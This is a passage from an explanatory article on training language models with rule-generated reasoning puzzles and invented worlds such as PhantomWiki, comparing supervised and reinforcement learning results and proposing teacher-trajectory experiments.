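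In one example, the program fills a grid with random numbers, and the task is to find the path from the top left to the bottom right with the smallest sum, moving only right or down.

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |

The path with the lowest total, 24, goes down the left side and along the bottom. The checker finds it by calculating the lowest total for reaching each square in turn. A language model wrote the rules but did not have to solve the puzzle. A student learns no facts about the world from the numbers.

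He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 16,000 of these problems. Its accuracy rose from 65.9% to 75.2% on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, from 82.3% to 91.4% on GSM8K, and from 9.8% to 14.0% on AIME 2024, though Qwen2.5 models had memorised some of the AIME questions. The BBH result needs some caution because a model produced many of the keywords after being shown one problem from each BBH task. No test questions entered the training data this way, but the training tasks may resemble the test more than independently chosen tasks would. On BBEH, a harder successor to BBH, accuracy rose from 11.2% to 14.3%, while always giving each task's most common answer would score 13.1%.

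Using code to determine the correct answers made a large difference on BBH. When the language model's own answers served as the reference instead, the student scored only 68.8%. Variety also seemed to help. With the total held at about 16,000 problems, the student scored 75.2% with 400 programs and 69.9% with 100. However, it scored 71.2% with 25 programs, so scores did not rise steadily with the number of programs.

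*Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2026) uses fewer but more general tasks, including planning, formal logic, grammar and systems of equations. Its programs do not reuse a fixed puzzle. A planning generator, for example, creates the possible actions and their effects as well as the starting position. Independent software, such as a theorem prover, checks the answers, and for some tasks the programs also write out the solution steps.

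Lacombe and colleagues added this material to 500 million tokens of ordinary training text. The resulting models assigned higher probability to the correct answers on a set of reasoning benchmarks and predicted ordinary text slightly better. The best mixture was about one-third generated material. The models had fewer than 100 million parameters. Those that received the extra material also trained on more tokens in total, and the experiment did not include a control with the same amount of extra ordinary text. It also measured probabilities, not accuracy.

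### Objections to invented worlds

Rule-generated tasks are simple, and a model may learn to solve them without the reasoning they are supposed to teach. When Kabra and colleagues added details such as a date of birth to their search questions, a rare detail often led straight to the right article, so the model learned to paste the whole question into the search tool. It kept doing this on real questions. Asked which song Paul McCartney wrote for the performer of "Valotte", it repeated almost the same search six times and gave the wrong song. A model trained without the extra details first found that the performer was Julian Lennon and then answered "Hey Jude". Designers can remove such a shortcut once they notice it, and the success of the simpler questions shows that a task can be useful without being elaborate.

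The language is also narrow. Every PhantomWiki article follows a template, and none is ambiguous or leaves out something obvious. The gains on Wikipedia questions show that this does not prevent transfer, but it may be one reason why training on real questions works better when the test resembles them. Developers who want the best product can train on both kinds of question, though a researcher who wants to isolate reasoning may accept the lower score from invented questions alone.

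A more fundamental objection is that much real reasoning consists of recalling the right fact at the right time. A chemist answering the calcium carbonate question has to realise that molar masses matter and then remember them. If the prompt always supplies the facts, a student never practises this. Search training covers part of this skill, because the student has to work out what it needs to know, but Kabra and colleagues prompt it to rely on the search results and not on prior knowledge. Invented worlds are therefore better suited to testing whether a student can combine facts than to training it to answer questions from memory.

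Reinforcement learning on generated questions also omits the teacher's demonstrations, which could show useful habits to every model. Without them, only some models discover these habits. During search training, the Qwen models learned to make more searches when a question had more steps, Llama did so only up to a point, and Phi-4-mini did not.

### Teacher trajectories about invented facts

A mixed design would restore the demonstrations. A program would invent the facts and the question, a teacher would write the solution, and the student would train on that solution. For the velthite question, the teacher would still convert grams to moles and check its result, but it would have no reason to mention the molar mass of carbon dioxide. A filter could look for real names in case the teacher compared velthite with calcium carbonate, and a program could check the facts stated in the solution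 against the list of invented ones.

The training loss should also put more weight on the operations and control moves, because the question already gives the mass of tesk and the student can easily predict "36" when the teacher repeats it. The program can create a new world for every few questions to keep the student from memorising the invented facts.

Several experiments have tested parts of this design. Kabra and colleagues trained two models on solutions generated by the GSM-∞ program and compared this training with reinforcement learning on the same kind of problem.

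| Model | Test | Before | SFT on the program's solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM-∞ | 2.4% | 77.4% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | HotpotQA | 35.7% | 40.0% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GSM-∞ | 13.5% | 77.4% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HotpotQA | 59.4% | 57.6% | 66.6% |

SFT taught the models to solve the generated problems but improved their performance on real questions little or not at all. Kabra and colleagues conclude that SFT can overfit to the training task. That may be true of these solutions, but they came from a program that had the answers in advance and produced the same kind of direct calculation every time. The solutions include no exploration, doubt or backtracking, so the student had few reasoning patterns to copy. Trajectories from a teacher model might transfer better.

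In Tang and Yang's experiment with random tables, students learned a skill from a teacher, but they applied it only to invented tables. The result therefore does not show that the skill would help with real questions.

*Simulate to Generalize* (2026) comes closer to practical use. A teacher completes tasks by calling software services that a language model simulates, and students train on the teacher's reasoning and calls. Training on the calls alone lowered a 9-billion-parameter student's score on one benchmark by 18.4 points. The reasoning clearly helped the student, but real facts could have entered through the language model that simulated the services.

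PhantomWiki would allow a more direct test. A teacher could solve the 10,000 questions that Kabra and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, and a student could train on the teacher's correct trajectories. A second student could train on the same teacher's solutions to real-world questions of similar length and difficulty. If the first student did nearly as well as the second on new real-world questions with all the passages supplied, the real-world facts in the teacher's solutions would have contributed little to that kind of reasoning.
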